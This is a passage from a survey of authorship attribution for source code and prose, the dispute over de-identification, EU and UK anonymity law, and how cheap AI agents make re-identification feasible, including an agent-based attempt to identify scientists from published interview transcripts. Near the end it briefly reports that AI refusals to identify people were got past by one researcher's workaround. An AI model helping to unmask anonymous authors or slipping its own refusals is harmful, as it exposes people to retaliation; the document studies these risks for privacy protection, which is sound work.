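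Compilers can also optimise a program, rearranging it to run faster or take up less space. With 100 candidates, the lightest optimisation reduced accuracy from 96% to 93%, and both stronger levels reduced it to 89%. Each time, the team had compiled the known programs with the same settings. A real attacker would have to work out the settings from the executable, which earlier research had shown was possible.

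Stripping the symbols lowered accuracy more, by 24%, to a little over 70%. Symbols are the names of functions and other parts of the program that a compiler leaves in the file, and developers often delete them before release. The 96% accuracy had evidently depended a good deal on the names programmers choose. The loss might have been smaller if the team had selected new features for stripped programs. But the file format they used keeps some symbols even after stripping, and they stripped only unoptimised programs, whereas released software is often both optimised and stripped.

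Programs from outside the contest were harder to attribute. The team collected single-author projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compiled the individual files. Accuracy was 65% with 50 candidates, compared with 96% with 100 contestants. When projects borrow code from the same library, their authors look alike, and some people had only six files. A random guess would be right 2% of the time, so the method still narrows the pool a great deal, but 65% is too low to justify accusing anyone.

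### One fragment or a whole account

Most professional code has several authors, so an attacker may have only a few lines by the person they want to identify. *Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017) considers an employer that wants to know whether an anonymous contributor to a public project is on its staff. This is one of the few situations in which an attacker has a list of candidates.

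They took C++ projects from GitHub and used its version records to split each file into runs of consecutive lines that the same person had last edited. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines, and in a subset they examined closely, more than half were a single line. A random forest using much the same features as the contest study attributed 73% of single fragments correctly among 106 programmers, compared with the 1% expected by chance. In the subset, it misattributed 43% of the one-line fragments. Many of the errors involved trivial code that anyone might have written.

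Results improved greatly when the team knew that several fragments came from the same account, even without knowing whose it was. They classified each fragment separately and then averaged the probabilities. This helps because the wrong candidates that score well tend to differ from one fragment to the next, while the right one keeps scoring fairly well. Suppose A wrote two fragments. The classifier gives A 20% and B 25% for the first, and A 30% and B 5% for the second. The first fragment alone would point to B, but the averages are 25% for A and 15% for B.

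Two fragments raised accuracy to 95%, and 15 raised it to 99%. A deliberately weakened classifier improved from 38% on single fragments to 77% on pairs and 99% on groups of 50. An account is therefore a much greater risk to a contributor's anonymity than any one contribution. Someone who opened a new account for every change would leave an attacker with only single fragments, but would lose any reputation built under a pseudonym.

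Shared content probably contributed to the 99% figure. Dauber and colleagues drew known and anonymous fragments from the same body of work, and a person's fragments from one project share its subject, libraries and variable names. They acknowledged that mixing fragments from different places could inflate accuracy for this reason. They also required at least 150 fragments per person, and only 106 of the 1,178 programmers in their collection had that many. The labels also contain errors, because the version records attribute each line to whoever last changed it.

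### What language models add

The studies described so far relied on features that researchers had designed. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, instead used seven code language models, which are neural networks that had already learned general patterns from very large collections of code. They trained each model further on labelled programs to output the author's name. Their six datasets contain about 12,000 programs by 463 developers. For comparison, they trained a neural network of an older design from scratch, using paths through each program's syntax tree.

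The most accurate of the seven was DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Candidates | Older network | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++ | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Code Jam, Java | 74 | 94% | 99% |
| Code Jam, Python | 66 | 71% | 98% |
| GitHub, C | 66 | 77% | 96% |
| GitHub, Java | 39 | 97% | 100% |
| LeetCode, six languages | 198 | 32% | 74% |

The Python result suggests that the weak 2015 Python figure was due more to the method than to the language, though the two tests used different people and pool sizes. The pools are small, and in the GitHub datasets a model can again learn what someone works on as well as how they write.

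LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, was the hardest dataset for every model. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model separates programs by different authors. A model represents each program as a list of numbers, and the team measured how similar these lists were for pairs of programs by the same author and for pairs by different authors. They then scored the separation between the two sets of similarities from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). DeepSeek-Coder scored 0.99 on the GitHub Java programs, where its accuracy was 100%, and 0.67 on LeetCode, where it was 74%. Among the programs that the models got wrong, the score was 0.016, so pairs by the same author were about as similar as pairs by different authors.

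This measure does little to explain the failure, since it comes from the same models whose accuracy it is supposed to account for. The examples are more informative. One exercise is to check whether a number is a power of two. It has two main solutions, and most people choose the faster one, so their code shows little personal habit. Many also use the same stock names, such as *i* and *j* for counters and *ans* for the answer. Authors are therefore hard to tell apart when a task has one obviously best solution and everyone has learned it.

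Dipongkor and colleagues see further support in the differences between languages. C++ made up 62% of the LeetCode programs but had an average accuracy of only 64%, while C# made up 2% and had 94%. They conclude that variety of style matters more than the amount of training data. But 142 people in the dataset wrote C++ and only four wrote C#, so recognising a program as C# was enough to narrow the candidates to four. That alone could account for most of the gap in accuracy.

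Longer programs are also easier to attribute. Models process code as tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words, and DeepSeek-Coder splits a name like *addTwoNumbers* into four. Its accuracy on LeetCode programs was 50% for those of up to 50 tokens, 63% for 51 to 100, 73% for 101 to 200, and 76% for 201 to 500. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable attribution, because shorter snippets often contain only declarations and simple loops that look the same whoever writes them. However, accuracy rises gradually, with no sharp jump at 200 tokens, and 50% among 198 people is still about 100 times better than chance. The results for GitHub accounts suggest that having several short snippets by one person could make up for the limited information in each.

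### How well attribution withstands small changes

Dipongkor and colleagues also tested the effect of altering a program without changing what it does. They had the language model GPT-4o apply 28 kinds of change, such as renaming variables, swapping one type of loop for another and deleting comments, to LeetCode programs that at least one model had attributed correctly. Of about 114,000 altered versions, they kept the 35,498 that LeetCode still accepted as correct and that contained the requested change and no other.

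They then counted how often a change caused a model to name the wrong author. This happened in 16% to 29% of cases for six of the seven language models, and in 42% for the older network. The rate for the seventh model, Code Llama, was 57%, possibly because the team had the resources to retrain only a small part of it. Changes that affected more of the code, such as deleting comments and unused code or adding lines that print values, caused errors more often.

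The larger models relied on a few kinds of clue, such as names or keywords, and were easier to mislead than the smaller ones, which used many kinds and so had others left after a single change. The two models that were hardest to fool had been trained originally to treat a program and its renamed or reordered version as equivalent.

So a single edit usually fails to hide the author from most of these models, which fits the claim that coding style is hard to shed. Renaming variables worked much better with ALERT, an existing tool that chooses the new names using access to the inner workings of the model under attack. It succeeded in 67% to 80% of cases against the five models it could be applied to, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4o's renaming. An author wouldn't normally have that access. Still, renaming leaves a program's syntax tree intact, and this helps attribution only if the classifier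 uses the tree. Since ALERT succeeded without changing the programs' structure, these models must have depended heavily on names, which are the easiest part to change.

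## The case that test results overstate the risk

To train and score a classifier, researchers need plenty of work whose authorship is certain. So they choose contest entries, one-person projects and prolific blogs, and they usually test the classifier on more work from the same source. Critics accept the reported percentages but argue that each of these choices makes authors easier to tell apart than they would be for someone trying to identify who wrote a leaked memo or an anonymous patch. On this view, 95% accuracy on contest programs doesn't show that a classifier would do as well on other code.

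Of the 47 studies of code authorship that Horváth and colleagues surveyed, 25 use Google Code Jam and 15 use GitHub. The usual datasets mostly contain work by experienced programmers, with little student code and almost no code by several authors. Most of the tests are closed-world, and researchers seldom tested a trained classifier on data from a different source.

Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem, is common across security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences, including two on code attribution, and found at least some sampling bias in 90% of them. In one of its own experiments, a detector of malicious Android apps did well partly because the harmless samples came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. The address of Google's store was among the detector's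 five best clues that an app was harmless. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, the share of malicious apps it caught fell from 96% to 85%.

A code classifier can take a similar shortcut. Contestants often paste the same macros, abbreviations and input routines into every solution, so testing on new problems doesn't remove these templates. Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, considers them a plausible reason for the high accuracy on contest code, but didn't measure how much of the accuracy depends on them. A program that the same person writes at work may not contain the template.

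### The project or the person

In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) use "work context" to mean everything around programmers that shapes their code, including the part of the program they work on, its subject, the team's conventions and the tools. They tested their classifier on an existing set of 40 Java projects, each by a different person, training it on some files from each project and testing it on others. It reached 98% accuracy, but because each person's files all came from one project, the result doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the person or the project.

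To separate the two, they used IntelliJ IDEA, a large programming tool with about 500 contributors. They collected the methods (short, named blocks of code) that each developer had added and divided them by folder into training and test sets. In the easiest version, a developer's training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders deep inside the project. In the hardest, they came from different top-level parts of it. The developers and methods were the same in every version, and the training sets differed in size by less than 3%. From the easiest version to the hardest, the accuracy of their neural network fell from 48% to 22%, and that of their random forest from 42% to 20%.

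In the study by Bogomolov and colleagues, accuracy on single methods fell from 48% when the contexts were close to 22% when the classifier could no longer rely on nearby code, so more than half of the correct answers disappeared. They stress a larger contrast, between 98% for 40 authors and 22% for 21, but it exaggerates the effect of context because the 98% is for whole files, which are much longer than single methods. The drop could be larger than the fall from 48% to 22% for someone who changes employer, since all the IntelliJ code shares one set of conventions. However, a leak usually contains more than one method, and Dauber and colleagues found that combining many fragments from one account raised accuracy sharply.

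The age of the reference corpus also mattered. Bogomolov's team sorted each developer's methods by date into ten equal groups, most of them covering 4 to 12 months, then trained on one group and tested on later ones. Accuracy for the most distant groups was less than a third of that for the closest. The team acknowledges that changes in the project itself may explain some of the drop. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy over two years, but with only 25 contestants.

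### Writing on different platforms

Prose is also harder to attribute across platforms. For *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) collected the writing of people who had publicly linked their accounts on two platforms, and tested up to 50 of them at a time. They used 500-word samples, combining tweets to reach that length. Accuracy was 83.5% when the known and anonymous samples came from the same platform, but 34.3% when they came from different ones, such as a blog and Twitter.

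People write differently on different platforms. Overdorf and Greenstadt found that, on the features they measured, a person's tweets differed from their blog posts almost four times as much as one half of their blog differed from the other. With ten authors, keeping only the features that were most stable across platforms lowered accuracy from 38% to 31%, evidently because the habits that best distinguish people also change most between platforms.

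The team recovered much of this loss. Adding tweets by other people to the training data helped the classifier learn how Twitter changes everyone's writing. Averaging the results over several samples also helped, and these techniques raised accuracy to as much as 70%. When both accounts were large, the team could also train a classifier on each and test it on the other. Combining the two results gave higher accuracy than the simple method achieved within a single platform. Moving to another platform therefore protects someone with only a few posts much better than someone with a large account.

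Overdorf and Greenstadt also tried three pseudonyms whose owners had at first kept them secret and later acknowledged them, each time with ten candidates:

| Pseudonymous writing | Known writing | Simple method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog parodying Steve Jobs, 53,000 words | Tweets, 34,500 words | 70% | 100% |
| Parody Twitter account, 11,000 words | Blog, 2,500 words | 3% | 22% |
| Novelist's tweets under a pen name, 30,000 words | Blog, 171,000 words | 0% | 5% |

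A random guess would be right 10% of the time, so the method did worse than chance on the novelist, even though it had by far the largest sample of known writing for that case. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a large reference corpus is of little use if the author has adopted a different voice, and that accuracy on cooperative volunteers is a poor guide to the risk for any particular pseudonym.

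### Doubts about compiled programs

Investigators trying to identify who wrote malicious software usually have only the compiled file. In *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017), Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues re-tested three published methods for compiled programs, including the decompiling method of Caliskan and colleagues. On contest programs, that method's accuracy fell to about 20% with more than 700 candidates, whereas Caliskan and colleagues had reported 83% with 600.

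The two results are hard to reconcile. Alrabaee's team used different programs and several compilers, and they describe a different type of classifier from the original random forest, so some of the gap may come from how they rebuilt the method. With 50 authors, changing the compiler lowered accuracy from 79% to between 54% and 66%, depending on which compiler was used.

Alrabaee and colleagues also examined which features the methods ranked highest. Some came from routine code that the compiler inserts, and others reflected what a program does more than how its author writes. Some were names containing arbitrary numbers, which the disassembler had invented for functions whose real names were lost. These numbers can't reflect an author's style, but in a small sample they may happen to coincide with one author's files.

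These objections are weaker against the original result of 96% accuracy for 100 programmers. Traces of the compiler can't explain it, because Caliskan and colleagues used the same settings for everyone. Accidental numbers probably don't explain it either, because the same features worked on new people. The objections matter more for files from outside controlled tests, where the compiler and its settings vary.

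Alrabaee's team had no known authors to check against when they tested the methods on real malware, so they assumed that variants of the same malware had the same author or group. They used each method to sort the functions into clusters and judged the clusters by hand. With the decompiling method, 28% of the clusters were correct in one malware family and 92% in another. Variants of a family copy code from each other, so even a perfect score would show that the method can recognise the family, but not whether anyone can identify a malware author by style.

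### From contests to classrooms

The lowest scores come from Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*. They trained the code language model CodeBERT to name authors, and applied the same procedure to contest programs and to coursework from a technical university:

| Authors | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Random first guess |
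|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active contestants | 500 | 69.9% | 87.9% | 0.2% |
| Most active contestants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Contestants in 2022, ten solutions each | 636 | 27.9% | 51.2% | 0.16% |
| Contestants in 2018, ten solutions each | 1,000 | 11.3% | 36.5% | 0.1% |
| Students, set assignments | 690 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.14% |
| Students, their own projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.84% | 0.12% |

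Top-1 accuracy was 70.7% for one group of 1,000 contestants and 11.3% for another. The main known difference between the groups is how much code each person had supplied, although the data also came from different archives and years. For the students, the model did no better than guessing. Its 0.06% accuracy isn't meaningfully below the random rate, because in a dataset of only 2,487 programs it amounts to a single correct answer.

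Yemets and Horváth tested each author only on tasks left out of that author's training data. Otherwise, a classifier might match two versions of the same exercise and appear to recognise a person. Holding out tasks should make a test harder, but it probably isn't why the students' scores were so low. In Horváth's separate benchmark, accuracy was lower when tasks were mixed randomly than when they were held out, for both students and contestants. However, the random split also changed the amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of holding out tasks.

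CodeBERT wasn't the only model with this weakness. Yemets and Horváth report results for a character-level convolutional network, which learns from short runs of characters and starts with no knowledge of code. It was right 95%, 94% and 89% of the time among 100, 200 and 500 contestants, but 18%, 12% and 8% of the time among the same numbers of students. Other types of network showed a similar gap. These results come from Horváth's benchmark, whose datasets overlap, so Yemets and Horváth treat them as supporting evidence, not independent replications.

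More code per person did not close the gap either. Going from five to 13 solutions per contestant raised accuracy from 53.5% to 93.7%, while going from five to 15 files per student raised it only from 4.3% to 7.8%. Accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.8 in both cases, but it started so low for the students that the gain hardly mattered. If every further tripling of the files had the same effect, reaching 50% would take roughly 450 files per student.

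Letting the classifier abstain helped with contestants, where its most confident answers were almost all correct. It helped much less with students, and on the set assignments it didn't produce usable accuracy. These results weaken the common argument that weak attribution methods can still be dangerous if they give an answer only in the easy cases.

Yemets and Horváth suggest several reasons for the difference. Beginners haven't settled into habits, and they work from the same instructions, examples and partly written programs. Their submissions are short, though the larger projects may exceed the 512 tokens that CodeBERT can process. Some students switched between C, C++ and Java. Some may have copied or had help, so the name on the submission would not be the real author's. Students who designed their own projects had more freedom to write distinctive code, but the model did no better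 with them, so rigid assignments can't be the whole explanation. The study didn't test these causes separately.

### What a failed classifier leaves open

A low score can be due to the classifier. CodeBERT scored 11.3% on 1,000 contestants with ten solutions each, but Bogomolov and colleagues reached 94.8% with a random forest on 1,600 contestants with nine each. Their own neural network reached only 79.3% on the same programs, which they attribute to the small number of examples per author. The 1,600 contestants hadn't all solved the same problems, which made the task somewhat easier, but the CodeBERT result alone would still lead readers to badly underestimate how identifiable contestants are from ten programs.

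This explanation fits the students' results less well, because a random forest failed on them too. In Horváth's benchmark, it averaged 0.4% accuracy on the set assignments and the students' own projects. But those datasets contain only three or four programs per student, and some of these were reserved for testing. Other coursework was easier to attribute. In a Python course with 500 students, the best network identified the right student 37% of the time, 185 times the rate for random guessing. Yemets and Horváth warn against describing such results as chance.

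Their other caveats support the same view. All the coursework came from one university, they did little tuning of the model, and they couldn't match the students to contestants with equally long records. They conclude that accuracy in contests can't justify using these tools to accuse students. The evidence supports that claim well, though it is narrower than saying that code is anonymous.

This argument applies less to an experienced developer with years of public code. Such a person has settled habits, doesn't start from a teacher's template and has left a large reference corpus, so the classroom results are almost no guide to their risk. In these respects they resemble the most active contestants, for whom CodeBERT put the right name among the first ten 88% of the time in a pool of 1,000. The comparison isn't exact, since those contestants' known and anonymous programs both came from the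 contest, and the IntelliJ results suggest that an attacker would be much less accurate across different settings.

An attacker may also have more than the finished code. In six comparisons with 100 or 200 students each, Horváth added information from the version history, such as when students saved changes, how large the changes were and how close to the deadline they worked. Average top-1 accuracy rose from 9.4% to 23.3%, and top-10 accuracy from 34% to 58%. For verification, the share of cases in which a correct pairing of student and program scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 56% to 75% (chance is 50%).

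In the dataset Horváth analysed most closely, nine of the ten most useful features described this activity, and the tenth was average function length. The pattern may partly reflect timetables or course rules, and students who work offline and upload everything at the end leave little trace of their activity. Even so, a team that publishes an anonymised project with its version history intact may reveal its members' working hours and rhythm, even if it renames variables and reformats the code.

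## The case for judging anonymity against a likely attacker

Most strangers would have little evidence of who wrote an anonymised program, but a lecturer with a class list and last term's coursework may be able to identify the author. Defenders of the third view start from this difference. They accept that no release has zero risk, and they want publishers to estimate who would try to identify the author, what means those people have, and how a match would harm the author. A one-in-twenty chance of being named might be acceptable for someone who reviewed a film but not for someone who reported their employer to the police.

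El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, point out that statisticians have estimated re-identification risks for decades so they can share census and survey data. Both developed similar methods for health records and worked for Privacy Analytics, a company in that business. IAPP's *Does De-Identification Work* quotes another specialist, Daniel Barth-Jones, who compares de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which people consider worthwhile because they greatly reduce a risk, even without a guarantee.

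### The dispute over de-identification

De-identification means removing or blurring the details in a dataset that point to individuals. In June 2014, Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF argued in ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* that de-identification protects privacy when done properly, and that commentators had misread the research on re-identification. Narayanan and Felten replied within weeks in *No silver bullet* (2014) that there was no evidence, in theory or in practice, that de-identification withstands someone who is trying to identify people.

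They disagreed about what a demonstrated attack proves. Cavoukian and Castro noted that the Netflix attack had identified only two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%. Narayanan and Felten compared this to seeing a video of someone hacking a car's security system and dismissing it because thieves had so far broken into only one such car in a million. El Emam and Arbuckle answered that a security flaw affects every copy of a system, whereas re-identification has only some probability of succeeding for each record. They are right, but that doesn't justify the 0.0004% figure. The Netflix team had looked for only a few dozen people, so the figure includes some 480,000 subscribers whom nobody had tried to find.

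The more important disagreement was about which attackers to consider. Narayanan and Felten criticised Cavoukian and Castro for considering only attackers who use free public data and try to identify nearly everyone in a dataset. That leaves out the spouse, neighbour, data broker or political rival who will follow up an uncertain lead, and the opportunist who will settle for whoever is easiest to find. An attack that works on only 1% of the US population would still expose over 3 million people. El Emam and Arbuckle agreed that acquaintances are a realistic threat but said their method already accounted for them.

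Estimates of re-identification risk can depend heavily on the assumed attacker, as the Heritage Health Prize showed. This was a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from insurance claims. El Emam's team de-identified the claims and estimated a 0.84% probability of re-identifying a patient. The organisers then asked Narayanan to attack the data before release. He estimated that up to 12.5% of patients were identifiable, about 15 times the first estimate.

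According to El Emam and Arbuckle, the higher figure is based on an attacker who knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of the patients had at least seven codes, and an attacker who knew seven could single out roughly half of those patients, which gives 12.5%. El Emam and Arbuckle called this assumption unrealistic because most patients don't know many of their own codes, and they stressed that the attack hadn't identified anyone. Narayanan objected that El Emam had assumed an attacker who didn't know the order of events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm.

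The 0.84% and 12.5% figures are each the probability of a match for one imagined attacker, not a measure of how often real attackers succeed. Both could be right for attackers with different knowledge, so Narayanan and Felten went too far in concluding that calculating such probabilities is meaningless. The estimates are useful if the publisher says which attacker each one assumes, but quoting only one of them as "the risk" is misleading.

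The defenders also cited past attacks. El Emam and colleagues had reviewed 14 known attacks and found that only two were on data de-identified to existing standards, both with very low success rates. But two attacks are weak evidence of safety, and Narayanan and Felten say that most re-identification work never becomes a paper, often because it is too simple. When New York City released logs of about 173 million taxi trips, outsiders easily identified the drivers and cabs. ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), Castro's reply, blames this on a poor technique for disguising the identity numbers. Narayanan and Felten say that better-disguised numbers would still have left the detailed trips in the data, which might identify people in other ways.

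The two sides differed least over data with very many details about each person. Cavoukian and Castro conceded that publishers may have to restrict such data to researchers who sign legal agreements. Narayanan and Felten replied that such agreements replace de-identification and do not prove that it works.

Prose and code belong in this category, because even one post or program has a great many measurable features. A hospital can replace a patient's full date of birth with the month and year, which by Cavoukian and Castro's figures cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 4.2%. An essay has no such column to make vaguer, so the defenders' good results with health records don't apply to text released word for word, though it still makes sense to ask, as they do, who will see the data.

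### The legal tests

European law takes a similar approach. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under recital 26, one of its explanatory passages, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains how to apply the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The likelihood of identification must be "insignificant", though not necessarily zero. A method of identification doesn't count if it would be impossible or illegal to use, or would take disproportionate time, money or labour. However, an illegal method does count if there is evidence that the people concerned will ignore the law.

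The EDPB's draft guidelines advise against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because someone may identify a person by accident or under compulsion. This contradicts Castro, who argued that the real risk depends on incentives and was no more worried about the average computer scientist re-identifying people than about the average chemist building a bomb. The guidelines do count the value of a match to the attacker, to the extent that it offsets the cost of finding one.

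The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), that the same text could be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to an outside firm with codes in place of names. According to Clifford Chance's summary, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court found that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, but that whether the authors were identifiable depended on the context. The agency still had to tell the authors who would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

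By the same reasoning, a peer review or an essay relates to its author, so the only remaining question is whether anyone can identify that author. A program expresses fewer opinions, but under the EDPB's draft, information also relates to a person if someone uses it to evaluate or influence them. An employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous patch would be using the code in this way.

When a publisher releases a work to everyone, the readers to consider include skilled ones. The EDPB cites an earlier case about a press release. Because the release was meant for the press, the court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out.

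In early December 2026 none of this had been replaced, but two changes were in progress. The EDPB's guidelines were still a draft, after a consultation that closed on 30 October. The European Commission had proposed amending the definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Under the EDPB's stricter draft, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass the data on and the recipient may be able to identify people, the data are personal for both.

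The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, didn't adopt the Commission's wording. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the Council would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The existing definition still applies because the Council has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, in its *Data Privacy Ranking*, counts more than 1,000 amendments by members of the Parliament.

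The UK's data protection regulator uses a "motivated intruder" test. The publisher imagines someone who wants to identify a person but has no prior knowledge of them. This intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit burglary. The test is easy to apply because a publisher can ask someone who fits that description to try. Used alone, however, it omits the colleagues and relatives Narayanan and Felten worried about, who already know a good deal about the author.

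### Why cheaper attacks change the answer

All these tests depend on what an attack costs, so a text can stop being anonymous when attacks become cheaper, even if the text stays the same. If one attempt to identify an author costs *C* and succeeds with probability *s*, it pays off on average when a correct match is worth more than *C* ÷ *s* to the attacker.

An investigator who spends five hours on each author at $40 an hour pays $200 per attempt. If 27% of attempts succeed, a match must be worth about $730 to justify the work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, which are programs that search the web and weigh the evidence on their own, at $1 to $4 per profile. At $4 and the same success rate, a match need only be worth about $15. Many people who wouldn't pay $730 to learn who wrote a rude review might pay $15.

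Lermen and colleagues stress that the agents don't necessarily exceed human ability, since they use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. But the agents make it worthwhile to investigate more people. An attacker with $2,000 could pay that investigator to look into ten authors, or run an agent on at least 500.

Under recital 26, effort that once counted as disproportionate may no longer do so. The EDPB's draft says that AI agents will probably reduce the time and money needed for re-identification, and that previously anonymous data become personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. *EDPS v SRB* also protects fewer releases, because a recipient without technical staff can now buy the technical ability it lacks. The draft already counts a method as available to a company that could easily hire someone to carry it out. The motivated intruder is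 still an ordinary person without special training, but can now use software that does much of an investigator's work.

For public releases, this brings the third view closer to the first. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, which works well if the publisher still controls the data and can withdraw access. But nobody can withdraw a public text from everyone who has a copy, as Narayanan, Huey and Felten pointed out in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (2015), so anyone who publishes one also has to consider likely future attackers, about whom they know very little.

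### The interviews with 125 scientists

Anthropic, an AI company, released partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research. The projects remained recognisable, and scientists publish papers about their projects under their own names.

Two studies tested whether scientists in the release could be identified. Li, whose work Lermen and colleagues summarise, used AI agents to compare the projects with published papers, and matched six of the 24 scientists examined to named people. Lermen's team chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Its agent named 11 of them and gave no name for the other 22. The team checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, a precision of about 82%. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

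Nobody has confirmed the matches with the scientists, and Lermen's team says neither study's accuracy can be fully verified. Even if all the team's judgements were right, 9 out of 11 is a small sample, compatible with a true precision from about 48% to 98%. The nine are 27% of the 33 scientists examined and 7% of all 125. The rate for the whole release probably lies between these figures, because the 33 were chosen for having said more about past work. The two sets of matches may overlap, so together they may cover fewer than 15 people.

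These uncertainties make little difference under the EDPB's draft. The transcripts relate to the scientists because they contain the scientists' opinions and describe their work. Anyone can read them, and an attempt costs a few dollars. An attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a dataset, provided the attacker can be reasonably sure who that is. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the inferred salaries is right, so the attack fails. Here the agent withheld most names, and a reader could check the names it gave against the transcripts and the papers, so the release would probably fail the anonymity test. The EDPB would then treat the whole set as containing personal data, including the transcripts that nobody can match, unless someone handled those separately.

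The Commission's proposed definition would probably make no difference, because any reader with access to such an agent has the means to identify people. A motivated intruder might well succeed too. Lermen and colleagues are computer scientists, but they describe their method as little more than giving a commercially available agent a summary of the person. Even without an agent, the transcripts were already vulnerable to any reader willing to spend hours searching for papers on the same projects.

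The harm to the scientists is harder to judge. Being identified would probably not harm someone who described routine use of a chatbot, but it might do considerable harm to someone who criticised an employer or mentioned an unpublished idea. A wrong match could also lead people to attribute those remarks to someone who never made them. The legal tests for anonymity don't depend on how much harm a match would do, but a publisher can consider this and hold back the few interviews in which the harm would be serious.

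### Controls that leave the text unedited

A publisher can also reduce the risk without changing the text, most directly by restricting access. The EDPB describes a research institute that keeps a table of medical data on secure systems and considers who might obtain it, including its own staff, hackers and people who receive it by mistake. Only someone who knew that a particular patient was in the table could identify that patient. The institute judges it extremely unlikely that such a person would get hold of the table, so it can treat the table as anonymous.

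This reasoning is less reassuring for the interviews. The people most likely to apply for access are other researchers, who might recognise a colleague's project without any software. The same applies to peer reviews. Restricting access keeps out most strangers but can still admit the readers who know the author best. Whoever grants access should therefore check applicants' fields as well as their credentials.

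Publishers often combine restricted access with a contract that forbids re-identification. The terms of use for the Heritage Health Prize included such a ban. El Emam and Arbuckle treat contracts as part of the risk assessment, and say that a publisher without a contract has to alter the data more. The EDPB gives contracts less weight than laws because the parties can revise or ignore them, and wants them used only to supplement technical measures. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* says that participants had similar doubts and recommended a new evaluation every two to three years.

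Anonymisation that is adequate under one carefully regulated arrangement may be inadequate elsewhere. The Commission planned measures to anonymise search data that Google's parent company must share with rival search engines. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, warned that these measures might not be sufficient in other circumstances and called for close monitoring of how well they worked in practice.

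Limits on bulk export work best against an attacker who has to search a large candidate pool. If a website let each account download 1,000 posts a day, one account would need five and a half years to collect the roughly 2 million posts in the blog study. An attacker with 100 accounts would need only 20 days, so the site would also have to detect accounts that work together. The limits do little to protect a single document. To identify one of the scientists, an attacker needs only one transcript, and the papers to compare it with are on other websites.

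A publisher can cheaply run a trial attack before releasing transcripts. At $1 to $4 per profile, running an agent on all 125 interviews would have cost $125 to $500. A publisher that knows who took part can also check every match, which Li and Lermen's team couldn't do. Nine correct matches in a trial would be a clear reason to hold back or restrict those transcripts.

A trial that identifies nobody is weaker evidence. If an attack on 33 transcripts from a large collection identified no one, the same attack might still work on nearly 9% of the rest. Narayanan and Felten also object that testing data against known attacks doesn't show whether it would withstand new ones. The Heritage Health Prize trial has the same limitation. It informed the decision to release the data, but Narayanan's reassurance rested partly on the lack of large public databases of medical records to compare the claims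 with, and such databases could appear later.

AI providers could also monitor how people use their models and refuse requests to identify someone. Refusals may have protected some of the scientists in the test by Lermen's team, but the team doesn't say how many of the 22 cases without a name were refusals and how many were cases where the agent found too little evidence. Li got past the safeguards, and Lermen's team obtained its nine matches without Li's workaround.

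Providers probably can't make refusals reliable. Journalists, librarians and conference organisers have legitimate reasons to look for the researcher behind a project, so refusing all such requests would block much ordinary work. Providers also can't monitor someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer. Where monitoring is possible, it may catch a person who investigates thousands of authors, but it is less likely to catch one who investigates a former colleague, and it can't undo an identification that person has already made.

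A publisher also cannot check how often an AI company's refusals work or stop the company from changing its policy, whereas the EDPB wants contractual protections to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. Refusals may reduce casual attempts, but they are a poor reason to release a text that would otherwise be too risky to publish.

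## What language models and AI agents change

The risk of re-identification can rise even when the text stays the same, because a more capable attacker notices more clues in it and finds more outside evidence to compare them with. The first studies of language models tested only whether a model could infer facts about an author, but later ones asked it to identify the person.

### Inferring facts about an author

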